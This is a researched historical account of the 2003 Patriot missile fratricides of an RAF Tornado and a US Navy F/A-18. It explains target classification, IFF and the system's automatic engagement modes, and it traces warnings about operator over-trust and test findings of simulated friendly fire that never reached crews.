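# The Patriot fratricides of 2003 and the test findings that did not reach crews

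## How a Patriot battery classifies, identifies and engages a target

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Kevin Main and David Williams died in the Tornado and Nathan White in the F/A-18.

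In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two were the fratricides. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting weapons to the people who operate them.

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It began as an antiaircraft weapon, which the Army fielded in 1984 and upgraded in steps from 1988 to hit tactical ballistic missiles (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). These missiles burn their rockets only at the start of their flight and then follow a ballistic arc (U.S. Army 1997, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*). By 2003 they were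 Patriot's main target.

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) is a detailed unclassified account of how a crew works an engagement, but it predates those upgrades and leaves out the classified numbers. Its sequence still explains how the parts of an engagement fit together, though the battery it describes expected to face aircraft.

### The parts of a battery and the people who decide

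A Patriot battery, which the Army also calls a fire unit, has one radar, one control van, up to eight launchers, a generator truck and an antenna mast. The van's official name is the engagement control station. During an air battle, only the van is staffed, and its crew operates everything else remotely.

The radar antenna is a flat panel that does not rotate. A computer steers the beam electronically, so one antenna can search the sky, follow targets and guide missiles, but only within the sector it faces. The radar also handles identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that triggers a reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. A launcher carries four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or sixteen PAC-3 missiles, which hit it directly.

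The tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at the van's consoles. The U.S. Army divided the work in 1987 so that one operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. A third soldier runs communications.

The battalion command post, which Army documents call the information and coordination central (ICC), controls up to six batteries. It resembles the control van and has two consoles, for a tactical director and an assistant, but no radar. Its crew see what the batteries report and tracks from neighboring battalions and the brigade above. When two units give the same object different identities, the crew resolve the conflict. They can also order a battery to fire or to hold.

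In 2003 a US-led air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British inquiry.

### One track, from detection to launch

When a jet flies into the sector that a battery's radar covers, the radar detects it. Once the echoes are steady, the computer in the van keeps a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The van sends the track to battalion by data link. If another battery is already tracking the same object, the battalion's computer matches the two records, and the new battery receives any identity the others have established.

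Classification determines what kind of object a track is. The computer calculates the track's altitude, speed and trajectory and compares them with stored criteria. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how it uses the same figures to distinguish types of missile and predict where a missile will land. The result appears on the consoles as a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. From then on, the crew work from that symbol rather than directly from the raw measurements.

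Identification means deciding whether an object is friendly or hostile. In the 1987 design, the computer scores each track, adding points for friendly behavior, such as flying inside an agreed safe-passage corridor, and subtracting them for hostile behavior, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming. It labels the track an assumed friend or a friend if the score is high enough, hostile if it is low enough, and unknown if it falls in between.

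The computer recalculates the score every few seconds, using one of three sets of weights, depending on whether the setting is peacetime, heightened alert or war. Operators can override the score by hand. A valid reply to the encrypted IFF question overrides both the score and the operator's entry, and the track becomes a "true friend".

Whether the battery may then fire depends on the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets for the whole area or for parts of it:

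| Status | What the system may engage automatically |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing |
| Weapons tight | Hostile tracks |
| Weapons free | Hostile and unknown tracks |

Friends never qualify. To fire at one by hand, an operator must first change its identity to hostile.

For each track that qualifies, the computer works out how long the battery can wait before firing by subtracting the missile's flight time from the time the target needs to reach a defended place. If the target will arrive in 60 seconds and the missile needs 40, the crew have 20 seconds left. The computer queues the targets, mainly by the importance of what they threaten and the time available, and re-sorts the queue every second.

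Depending on the mode, a person or the computer then decides to engage. The computer selects a launcher, the radar set sends a final IFF query, and the missile launches. On the screen, the broken hexagon around the target's symbol becomes solid. The radar steers the missile toward the target. In the last stretch, a PAC-2 sends its own data on the target back to the van's computer, while a PAC-3 uses its own seeker. Hawley notes that the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

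### Why the two judgements are separate

Classification determines what an object is, and identification determines whose it is. A radar can measure most of what is needed to tell aircraft from missiles, but speed and altitude reveal little about whether a fighter is Iraqi or British. Identifying the fighter takes a coded reply, a flight plan, or a report from someone who has watched it since takeoff. Hawley's outline of an engagement puts the questions "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" together in the first stage, where the radar detects and classifies the object and people apply outside information and context. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from the PAC-3 period, also lists target classification and target identification as separate functions of the radar.

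The 1987 sequence has nine events, which include identification but not classification. This was reasonable for a battery that expected aircraft, since nearly everything in its sky would be an aircraft and the hard part was determining whose it was. Ballistic missile defense made it much more important to determine first what an object was.

A friendly jet that the system correctly classifies as an aircraft has several protections, even if its transponder is dead. It can earn points by flying the agreed corridor. It may also remain unknown, and under weapons tight the system does not fire on unknowns automatically. If the system classifies the same jet as a missile, these protections mostly stop working, because no one expects an incoming missile to use a safe-passage corridor or to have a friendly pilot. The crew then considers whether there is time to stop it. A missing IFF reply should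 make the crew reconsider firing on an aircraft, but it is what they would expect from a missile.

According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and by other characteristics, "including the lack of an IFF response". A failed transponder therefore left an aircraft unidentified and also helped it meet the criteria for a missile. Once the aircraft was displayed as a missile, the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification. The British board concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

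### Why a descending aircraft can look like an anti-radiation missile

An anti-radiation missile (ARM) homes on a radar's transmissions, so the radar that a Patriot crew needs to see the missile also guides it in. The crew can stop transmitting, but in the 1987 design the switch that does so also ends all searching and tracking and destroys any Patriot missile already in flight. The Army also gave batteries decoys, which crews were to place 400 to 600 meters to one side of the radar. Otherwise, the crew must shoot the missile down quickly, and in 2003 the rules of engagement allowed a battery to do so in self-defense without waiting for permission.

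On radar, an anti-radiation missile approaches at speed while losing height, and so does a fast jet descending to an airfield near or beyond the battery. The main difference is that the jet will turn or level off, while the missile will keep coming. A crew that waits to see which happens uses up the time it has to defend itself.

How often Patriot mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile (ARM) depends on how broad its classification criteria are. In 2003 the criteria in its computer covered the many types of ARM available worldwide, and the Ministry of Defence called them "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria put fewer friendly aircraft at risk, but they depend on accurate intelligence about the enemy's stock, and a missile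 that falls outside them can get through to the radar.

### What an IFF reply proves, and what silence does not

IFF has several modes, which can work alone or in parallel. Two matter most for 2003. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, and all coalition aircraft used it in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted. An enemy who overheard a Mode 1 code might copy it, whereas a valid Mode 4 reply is very strong evidence of a friend, and the software treated it that way. In the 1987 version the final check before launch worked as follows. (Mode 3 is another unencrypted code, familiar from air traffic control.)

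| Result of the last IFF question | Effect |
|---|---|
| Valid Mode 4 reply | Cancels the engagement and makes the track a "true friend" |
| Valid Mode 1 or Mode 3 reply | Puts a hold on the engagement |
| No valid reply | Launch goes ahead |
| IFF equipment not available | Computer skips the check, and launch goes ahead |

As the last row shows, a battery that cannot send an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation reaches the same result as one that sends it and receives no reply.

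A battery may get no valid reply to an IFF interrogation for many reasons. The aircraft's transponder may have failed without the crew knowing. The British inquiry found that certain power failures in the Tornado's IFF might give no warning in the cockpit, and judged such a failure the most likely explanation for the missing reply. The aircraft may be answering in a mode for which the battery has no codes. The exchange can also go wrong, and the 1987 consoles had separate alerts for a garbled reply and for an interrogation still incomplete after four seconds. The target may also be an enemy aircraft or missile, which will not reply.

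How strongly a failure to answer suggests an enemy depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer, that enemy missiles never answer, and that a thousand friendly flights pass the battery for every missile fired at it. Ten of every eleven silent tracks would then be friendly. The flight path should shift those odds a good deal, since most of the ten will be cruising past in ways that no missile would. It shifts them less where the criteria for classifying a track as a missile are broad.

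### Who fires: engagement mode, launcher status and links to battalion

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The 1987 manual calls the automatic mode "preferred", though Hawley recalls that the guidance when the Army first fielded Patriot was not to use it. The time operators had to stop an automatic engagement, called the operator override time, could be set from 0 to 30 seconds.

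Patriot's computer classifies objects even in semi-automatic mode, and it may also identify them automatically, because identification has a separate switch. The operator usually approves the top item in a queue that the computer has built from its own classification, identification and estimate of how soon each object must be hit. This approval is a useful check only if the operator has grounds for doubting the symbol on the screen.

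The setting could also differ by type of target. Hawley describes the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". This appears to mean that the system needed a person's authorization to fire at anything it classified as an aircraft, but could fire without it at anything it classified as a ballistic missile, including a misclassified aircraft.

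Launcher status is a further control, independent of the mode. A launcher on standby cannot fire until it is moved to ready, even when the battery is in automatic mode and has a target at the top of its queue. After the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before a launch. In automatic mode with a qualifying target, however, the order "Bring your launchers to ready" is in effect an order to fire, although it sounds like an order to prepare, because a launcher fires as soon as it is moved to ready.

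In the British account of the Tornado, "autonomous" means that a battery is working without its normal links to battalion. It does not mean automatic firing, which Hawley and others call "lethal autonomy". The Army expected batteries to lose these links at times, because of jamming or because the command post was moving or destroyed. In 1987 it had a procedure that let batteries in that position pass tracks directly to each other.

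Without its links, a crew loses much of its information, including what other radars have detected and the identifications other units have made. Losing the links does not put the battery into automatic mode. The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating autonomously, with its communications equipment still on the way from the United States, but according to the Ministry of Defence the crew launched the missile. The crew could reach battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. Their Mode 4 interrogator was working that night, but no one had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the British board thought the missing links might have been part of the reason.

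## Automatic mode from the original design to 2003

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode, according to Hawley. By 2003 crews normally used that mode against ballistic missiles. Most of the public account of this change comes from Hawley, who was involved for much of that period.

Hawley was an air defense officer in the early 1970s and knew two of Patriot's predecessors, Nike Hercules and Hawk. He then earned a doctorate in psychology and began working on Patriot late in the decade. He called his 2017 history "a mostly personal story", and its publisher, the Washington research institute CNAS (2017), noted that the views in it were his own and not necessarily the Army's. He also has a stake in the story, because he argued against relying on automatic mode and lost. Army manuals and his own earlier reports support parts of his account and contradict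 others.

### Engagement logic from Safeguard

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gave operators somewhat more computer help than Hawk had, but they still ran the engagement. Automatic mode was a much bigger step. Hawley asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where its logic had come from, and the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley gives no date for this conversation and cites no document, so the Safeguard origin rests on his memory of it.

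Safeguard was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, the computer ran almost everything. Hawley considers that a reasonable design. Friendly aircraft do not fly at the edge of space, so an object falling along a missile's path there was very unlikely to be a friend. A nuclear warhead that got through would also do so much damage that commanders would accept a great deal of risk to stop it.

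Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly fighters, transports and helicopters also use. Classification and identification errors are much more likely there, and an error can kill a friendly crew. Hawley's main complaint is that the designers carried the automatic mode over without thinking hard about this difference. The mode also gave operators few ways to influence the computer's decisions short of stopping an engagement.

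Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes closely match adjacent steps on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it gives the operator a limited time to veto. The difference matters most when a crew is confused or still trying to reach battalion on the radio, because in automatic mode their hesitation does not stop the launch.

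### The early studies and the first guidance

Between the late 1970s and 1984, Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to fight. The studies indicated that it should not be preferred against aircraft, because the engagement logic was too "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

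Under the 1987 scoring scheme for identifying tracks, a friendly aircraft could look hostile. For example, a damaged friendly bomber with a dead transponder might cut across a prohibited zone to reach the nearest runway. It would lose points for entering the zone, just as an attacker would, and earn none for flying the agreed corridor. An operator who had heard that a damaged aircraft was coming home could hold fire, but the computer had no rule for this situation.

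The finding about brittleness comes from Hawley's 2017 account, which does not name the studies. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) cites a 1982 report that he and two colleagues wrote on measuring the performance of Patriot operators in simulators. That report confirms he was studying Patriot crews at the time.

He gives two reasons why the Army kept a mode that it told units not to use. One is convenience, since the logic was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations. The other is the saturation attack, in which too many targets arrive together for people to keep up. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual fits the second reason because it presents a battalion's 192 ready missiles as the firepower needed against large numbers of attacking aircraft.

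The same manual is hard to reconcile with the guidance Hawley remembers, because it describes automatic mode as the preferred one. It also told operators to choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures. The caution he remembers may have been in the June 1984 manual that this one replaced, in classified guidance or in the units' own procedures. The Army may also have changed its mind by 1987. It had endorsed automatic mode a year before the first ballistic missile upgrade, when Patriot's targets were still aircraft. The missile threat therefore cannot be the whole reason automatic mode became normal, although it was a much stronger argument for using it.

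### Ballistic missiles and the argument from time

The PAC-1 and PAC-2 upgrades, which began in 1988, gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles. These left crews much less time to act than aircraft did. To illustrate with round numbers, a jet flying at 250 meters per second takes more than five minutes to cover 80 kilometers, but a warhead falling at two kilometers per second takes 40 seconds. If the interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the warhead, the crew has 25 seconds to notice the track, check it, consult battalion and fire, and several warheads may be arriving at once.

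Hawley agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take a direct part in each step, and that they need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. He objected to using automatic mode as though nothing else had to change.

By 1997 the U.S. Army was describing ballistic missiles as "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in the regions where it expected to fight. It also judged that its likely opponents might be unable to mount a massive Soviet-style air attack. One of the old reasons for automatic mode, the mass raid by aircraft, had therefore weakened, and its replacement applied only to missiles.

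The Army also planned to deploy Patriot early to protect the ports and airfields where its forces would arrive, since an enemy would probably aim missiles at them. Friendly aircraft would be concentrated around the airfields. A crew has only seconds to engage a ballistic missile, which is a good reason to let a computer do it. But if the computer has misclassified a friendly jet as a missile, the crew has the same few seconds to discover the mistake.

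### The 1991 Gulf War

Patriot crews first fired at ballistic missiles in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot engaged missiles in both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

Hawley also mentions "a number of anecdotal reports" of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. He attributes them to classification and identification errors in automatic mode, but gives no dates, places or numbers. He writes that no such error led to a shootdown. The 2005 report is less clear, since it describes fratricide as a drawback of Patriot's use in the two wars, "particularly" the second. Hawley's statement is probably more reliable because it is later and more explicit.

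CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported that some Patriots in the 1991 war had shot at missiles that did not exist. The broadcast drew on interviews with Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in that war. The report does not confirm the near misses with aircraft, but it suggests that the system was already making errors about what was in the sky in its first war against missiles.

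Almost no one publicly discussed such errors at the time. Television networks showed Patriots exploding in the sky and presented the explosions as hits. President George H. W. Bush visited Raytheon, the manufacturer, and told its workers that the Patriot worked because of patriots like them. According to Cirincione, the program then began to receive a lot of money.

The success was soon disputed. Hawley's notes list a New York Times article of 17 April 1991, "Did Patriot Missiles Work? Not So Well, Scientists Say", and the physicist Theodore Postol's testimony on high miss rates to a House committee a year later. Cirincione's investigators found good evidence for only two to four intercepts out of 44. Many of the Patriots had exploded without hitting anything, which looked like a kill from the ground.

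Cirincione said the Army reacted angrily. By his account, it said that it knew of some problems, that publicizing them would help the enemy, and that it would fix them through normal product improvement. CBS News reported that the Pentagon did not concede until 2001 that Patriot had not worked in the first Gulf War. The Army and Raytheon declined to be interviewed on camera, so this part of the story comes from one side of the dispute.

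Hawley thinks the belief in Patriot's success did lasting damage. He says the Army came home from the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, grew complacent, and relied on automatic mode more than the evidence justified. In his 2007 report, he wrote that Patriot's culture after the war stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Soldiers continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

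Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have justified that belief. It would have shown that Patriot could hit a missile it had classified correctly, but not how often it might classify a jet as a missile. The critics also argued mostly about the hit rate, so a crew member who followed the controversy could have concluded that Patriot was likely to miss and still have trusted the symbol on the screen. Even after the Pentagon's admission, Hawley and colleagues, writing in 2005 to warn the Army about automation, stated that Patriot's success against the Scuds had "dramatically demonstrated" the value of automating engagements.

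### Hawley's unpublished paper of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defense school. He had read the research on how people work with automated systems, and he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode as it had in the war. He raised this several times with the people who developed the system and its training, and "got nowhere". He wrote an unpublished paper to focus these conversations, and the 2005 report later used the same title.

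According to the 2005 report, automation changes the operator's job from controlling the system to supervising a computer that controls it. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which may not make a job that anyone can do well. Hawley and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Some designers tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

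An operator in this position loses track of the situation, notices a fault late and takes longer to step in. Over months and years, manual skills and teamwork also fade. The report therefore rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training. A supervisor needs to know how to take over, what correct behavior looks like and why the computer does what it does. Simulators can help, but instructors cannot use them to rehearse undiscovered faults.

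Not all of this can date from 1992, because the 2005 report cites later research and the official inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns. It does not mention an earlier version. Hawley's 1994 report, which he wrote as a contractor for the Army Research Institute, is better evidence of his warnings before the war. It contains much of the same argument, including the point about logs, and names loss of situational awareness and loss of skill as the two main dangers.

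The 1994 report does not discuss fratricide or misclassified tracks, and its list of dangers does not include excessive trust in the computer, which investigators stressed after 2003. The 2005 version does discuss excessive trust, but it relies mainly on studies from 1996 and 1997. Hawley may have covered these subjects in the 1992 paper or in conversation, but the warning on record from before the war is the more general one that crews in charge of automated systems would be badly placed to step in when something went wrong.

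Hawley was also more critical of semi-automatic mode in 1994 than in his 2017 history, which described the operator as really in control. In the 1994 report he wrote that operators mostly made keyboard entries and pressed switches in response to the machine's decisions, which gave their superiors the impression that people had a meaningful role. He argued that real control required more than "perfunctory participation". If he was right in 1994, switching Patriot back to semi-automatic mode would not have been enough to make it safe.

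He proposed letting operators divide the work with the computer more finely. A crew could identify some or all tracks themselves and then let the computer handle the engagement, which would have given them some of the control he thought automatic mode lacked. His team was building a simulator on a personal computer to test such arrangements, but the Army's contract ended for lack of funds before they finished it. He was not sure the idea would work, and cited early studies in which flexible automation created its own problems.

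The Army deposited the 1994 report in its technical archives and gave it no other primary distribution. Hawley's 1992 paper had even fewer readers until 2004, when he gave it to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days later, Hawley saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer from the investigating team, who told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley is the source for this remark, and the warrant officer was speaking in hindsight.

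### Crew experience and training after 1991

Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave operators and crews less training. He gives no figures and cites no order or budget decision.

Hawley gives a slightly different account in his 2007 report, where he blames the air defense branch's "traditional" way of assigning people, which put inexperienced soldiers in key posts in the control van and at battalion. The word "traditional" suggests that the practice was older than the war, though it may have become worse afterwards. He also argued in 2007 that each upgrade made Patriot more complex and that training did not grow to match. Crews could therefore have fallen behind even if the Army had cut nothing. The Army's board of inquiry later criticized crew training for its "limited standard" and its reliance on rote drills. That supports his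 view of the state of training by 2003 but does not establish that standards had fallen since 1991.

The reductions would have seemed reasonable to people who expected automation to do more of the work. Hawley says that Patriot's developers had assumed from the start that automation would reduce the need for training. In 1994 he himself suggested that good decision aids might let the Army train operators in much less time, provided that the harder decisions moved up to headquarters with more skilled controllers. He also asked how much the Army was willing to pay for skilled people at the lower levels of command.

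When the U.S. Army issued a new Patriot manual in February 1997, it had not yet published the companion volume on tactics, techniques and procedures. In the manual, the Army assured readers that the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision".

From about the late 1990s, by Hawley's estimate, US law required air and missile defense systems to stay under "positive human control". He says no one ever clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice officials considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console.

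## What tests and exercises showed before the war

In its 1997 manual, the Army told crews that they could override any automatic engagement. By then, the US military had been testing for almost ten years whether Patriot crews would hold their fire on friendly aircraft. In several tests and exercises between 1988 and 2002, crews would have shot down friendly aircraft.

Philip Coyle, who directed the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that in such tests pilots flew real aircraft and soldiers operated the Patriots, but the missiles were simulated. He said the crews would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been live.

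The evidence involves three faults: Patriot could classify a track wrongly, the IFF exchange could fail, and a battery could lack information that other units had. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists who quoted officials or summarized documents after the 2003 shootdowns. Some of their reports may describe the same tests, so it is hard to tell how many separate tests they cover.

### Green Flag, 1988 and 1989

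Green Flag, a regular Air Force training exercise, simulated a battle in 1988 in which jamming blocked both radio and IFF. Fighters and Patriot batteries had separate engagement zones. When a fighter strayed into a missile zone, the Patriot crews "fired" on it half the time. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6 percent. These figures come from Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major who studied Patriot's friendly-fire history for a master's thesis at the Navy's postgraduate school. UPI (2003) reported them three weeks after the loss of the F/A-18.

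The percentages apply only to fighters that had strayed. If ten friendly aircraft a day strayed into Patriot zones, a 6 percent rate would still mean that crews fired at one about every two days.

At Green Flag, the crews could not tell whose aircraft they were looking at, which shows how much they depended on IFF for identification. Nothing in UPI's account suggests that Patriot mistook the fighters for missiles.

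Grosvenor, an Air Force major at an Army staff school, wrote in *Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)* (1991) that Green Flag exercises 88-3 and 89-4 had both shown the danger of putting ground-based missiles and friendly fighters in the same airspace. Fratricide rose, and ground units used more missiles. He gave no figures, to keep the paper unclassified. He wrote that air defense relied "almost exclusively" on IFF and a related coded system to identify friendly aircraft.

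UPI also reported, from published accounts, that Patriot units in the 1991 war were under weapons hold, the strictest control status, and did not fire on any allied aircraft. It presented Green Flag as a reason for that caution but cited no order or official to support the connection. If the connection is real, commanders had once responded to a bad test result by restricting when crews could fire. The restriction could have applied to aircraft even though crews used automatic mode against Scuds, since weapons control status can differ between aircraft and missiles.

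### The joint engagement zone and the test of August 1993

Before Patriot, fighters and surface-to-air missiles mostly avoided each other by staying in separate zones. Patriot's longer range made this difficult because its missiles could reach well into the fighters' airspace. The US Air Force in Europe and the Army's air defense command proposed a joint engagement zone, in which fighters and missile batteries would fight in the same airspace and the batteries would fire only at aircraft they had positively identified as hostile. This required new equipment that could recognize an aircraft without a coded reply from it.

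The Office of the Secretary of Defense chartered a joint test of the idea, which Grosvenor expected to finish in fiscal year 1994. His optimistic paper opens with an imagined battle in August 1996, in which the defenders shoot down 77 enemy aircraft inside a joint engagement zone and none of their own. He assumed that the new identification equipment would work.

In August 1993 the military tested Patriot and other air defense systems in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. This was probably part of the joint test that Grosvenor described, since the purpose and dates match. UPI quoted the results from a 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The council called them "disturbing" and wrote that attempts to coordinate fighter and missile intercepts in the same airspace had led to "unacceptably high levels of (simulated) fratricide". The quotation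 includes no number and does not separate Patriot's errors from those of other systems.

The council also found that a pilot becomes more vulnerable to fratricide at each handoff from one air controller to another. It noted that handoff problems had contributed to the accidental shootdown of helicopters in Iraq and to airliner accidents near airports. In his last e-mail home, Nathan White wrote that he would change frequencies and controllers twelve times on the way to his target.

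### A proposed one-minute delay

Military simulation experts also looked for a procedure that would protect friendly aircraft from Patriot when IFF failed. According to UPI, they presented a paper on it at a 1995 testing workshop at White Sands Missile Range. In their simulation, friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected flight paths within Patriot's range did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while every hostile aircraft was off the friendly path for at least 90 seconds.

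A crew that waited 60 seconds after acquiring a target could therefore distinguish most friendly aircraft from hostile ones, because by then most friendly aircraft would be back where they belonged. The experts calculated that this delay would cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 percent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Friendly aircraft that strayed for more than 60 seconds presumably account for the remaining 14 percent.

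The delay lets an attacker get closer, since a jet at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers in a minute, but Patriot apparently had enough range against aircraft to accept that. The result also depends on how the simulated pilots behaved, and a real attacker who knew the rule could stay in a friendly corridor longer.

The proposal also assumes that the screen shows an aircraft. A ballistic missile can arrive in less than a minute, so no crew could wait that long before firing at a track that the computer had classified as a missile. The delay might have prevented many of the errors in Green Flag, but it could not have protected a friendly jet that Patriot displayed as a missile.

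### The Pentagon reports of 1995 and 1996

Coyle's office covered the early joint tests in a 1995 official report. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, he wrote that some of the problems arose because the services and their weapons used different message formats, standards and terminology, and different algorithms for correlating tracks (deciding whether two radars were following the same object).

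A radar aircraft and a Patriot battery may both track a returning fighter that the radar aircraft has already labeled friendly. Even when both radars work correctly, each measures the fighter's position with a small error, so the two records may show it at points a few hundred meters apart. If the computers correlate the records, the battery receives the friendly label. If one computer treats them as separate objects, the battery has a track with no identity, and its crew may not know that anyone else has identified the fighter.

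Coyle told Government Executive that joint-service testing as far back as the early 1990s had identified communications problems in telling friend from foe. He said fixing them "clearly was not a priority".

The strongest phrase in the public record comes from a 1996 Pentagon report that CBS News quoted but did not name. According to that report, Patriot had "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. The phrase does not appear in an obvious candidate, *Theater Missile Defense* (1996), by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and the Defense Policy Board. *Theater Missile Defense* also contains no results from tests of Patriot against friendly aircraft.

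The National Research Council's 1996 report is another candidate for the unidentified Pentagon report, but its wording is only similar and the council is not part of the Pentagon. The council, Coyle and the Pentagon report could all have been describing the same set of joint tests, so it would be a mistake to count them as three separate findings.

The Defense Science Board's report helps explain why the air picture remained poor. The board found no joint design connecting defenses against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft. Each service was developing its own systems, and the board doubted that a wartime commander could "kluge together" an effective defense from them during a crisis. It called the work on joint command and communications "sluggish".

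The board wanted a network that would combine measurements from many radars into one picture accurate enough for any unit to fire on. It expected the network to help identify aircraft and avoid fratricide, but saw little evidence that the services were committed to building it. It warned of new fratricide problems only from enemy cruise missiles, which it said would create difficulties "not present in Desert Storm". The board's 1996 report did not mention that Patriot had already "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises.

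Five years later, the joint plan still did not exist. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), the officials who briefed its authors all agreed that no one had yet defined a concept that would work without endangering friendly forces.

### The exercises of 1997, 2000 and 2002

CBS News reported that the military had confirmed "friendly fire" problems with Patriots using simulated missiles in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. CBS News did not give the year of that exercise.

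*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Boese's article in Arms Control Today, gives more detail on two of these years. In April 2003, a spokesperson for Joint Forces Command, the US command responsible for training the services to fight together, said that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a joint field evaluation in March 2000. The spokesperson also said that an exercise in April 2002 had included "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces".

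The 2002 exercise took place less than a year before the invasion, so the problem was current when the units went to Kuwait. The military itself confirmed the errors, which is stronger evidence than critics' recollections. But its spokesperson did not say how many friendly aircraft flew safely past the batteries, so there could have been two errors in 20 flights or two in 2,000.

None of these statements gives a cause. The crew that "destroyed" the four F-16s may have seen them as unidentified aircraft because of a fault in IFF, as hostile aircraft because another unit had wrongly labeled them in the shared air picture, or as missiles because of a classification error.

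### Patriot's own operational tests

The joint exercises examined how Patriot worked alongside other forces. The Army also ran operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers used each new version of Patriot under realistic conditions. Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that a series of operational tests had shown the automated engagement logic to be "subject to air target (i.e., track) misclassification problems".

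Hawley did not name or date the tests, so readers cannot check his summary against the results. But his team had reviewed the available Patriot test reports and human-factors assessments back to the mid-1980s, as well as documents from the official inquiries into the shootdowns.

According to CSIS, the first two stages of the PAC-3 upgrade date to 1995 and 1998, and a limited user test of the third ran from March through June 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and Wu, 1996) sets out the Army's plan for an operational test of the second stage.

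The published results of PAC-3 testing mostly concern matters other than how well the system classified tracks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the Army had run only four operational tests of the PAC-3 before the war. Two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Two of three PAC-2 missiles hit their targets, both drone aircraft. UPI reported that the PAC-3 radar had broken down 2.4 times as often as expected in operational testing in 1999, a problem that later testing showed to be under control.

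To test whether the system would fire on a friendly jet, evaluators need friendly aircraft flying during the test, including some with failed transponders and some on flight paths that resemble a missile's. Testing whether a missile hits a drone cannot show how the system would treat those aircraft.

Hawley also noted that the Army assumed operators would compensate for the known weakness in classification, but no one tested whether they would. Testing this would have meant showing crews a friendly aircraft with a missile's symbol and recording how many noticed the error in time. Without such a trial, the Army did not know how many of the computer's mistakes a crew would catch.

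### Identification trials in Southwest Asia

After the war, the Army's center for lessons learned prepared a briefing on fratricide in Iraq and Afghanistan. Government Executive obtained its contents while the investigations into the Patriot shootdowns were still secret. The center wrote that tests had shown that electronic means of identifying aircraft had "low reliability". It cited past exercises and tests in Southwest Asia, the region that includes Iraq and Kuwait, as showing that the percentage of aircraft positively identified "remains too low", and it blamed "too many points of failure". Government Executive gave no dates or percentages for the exercises and tests and did not say who ran them.

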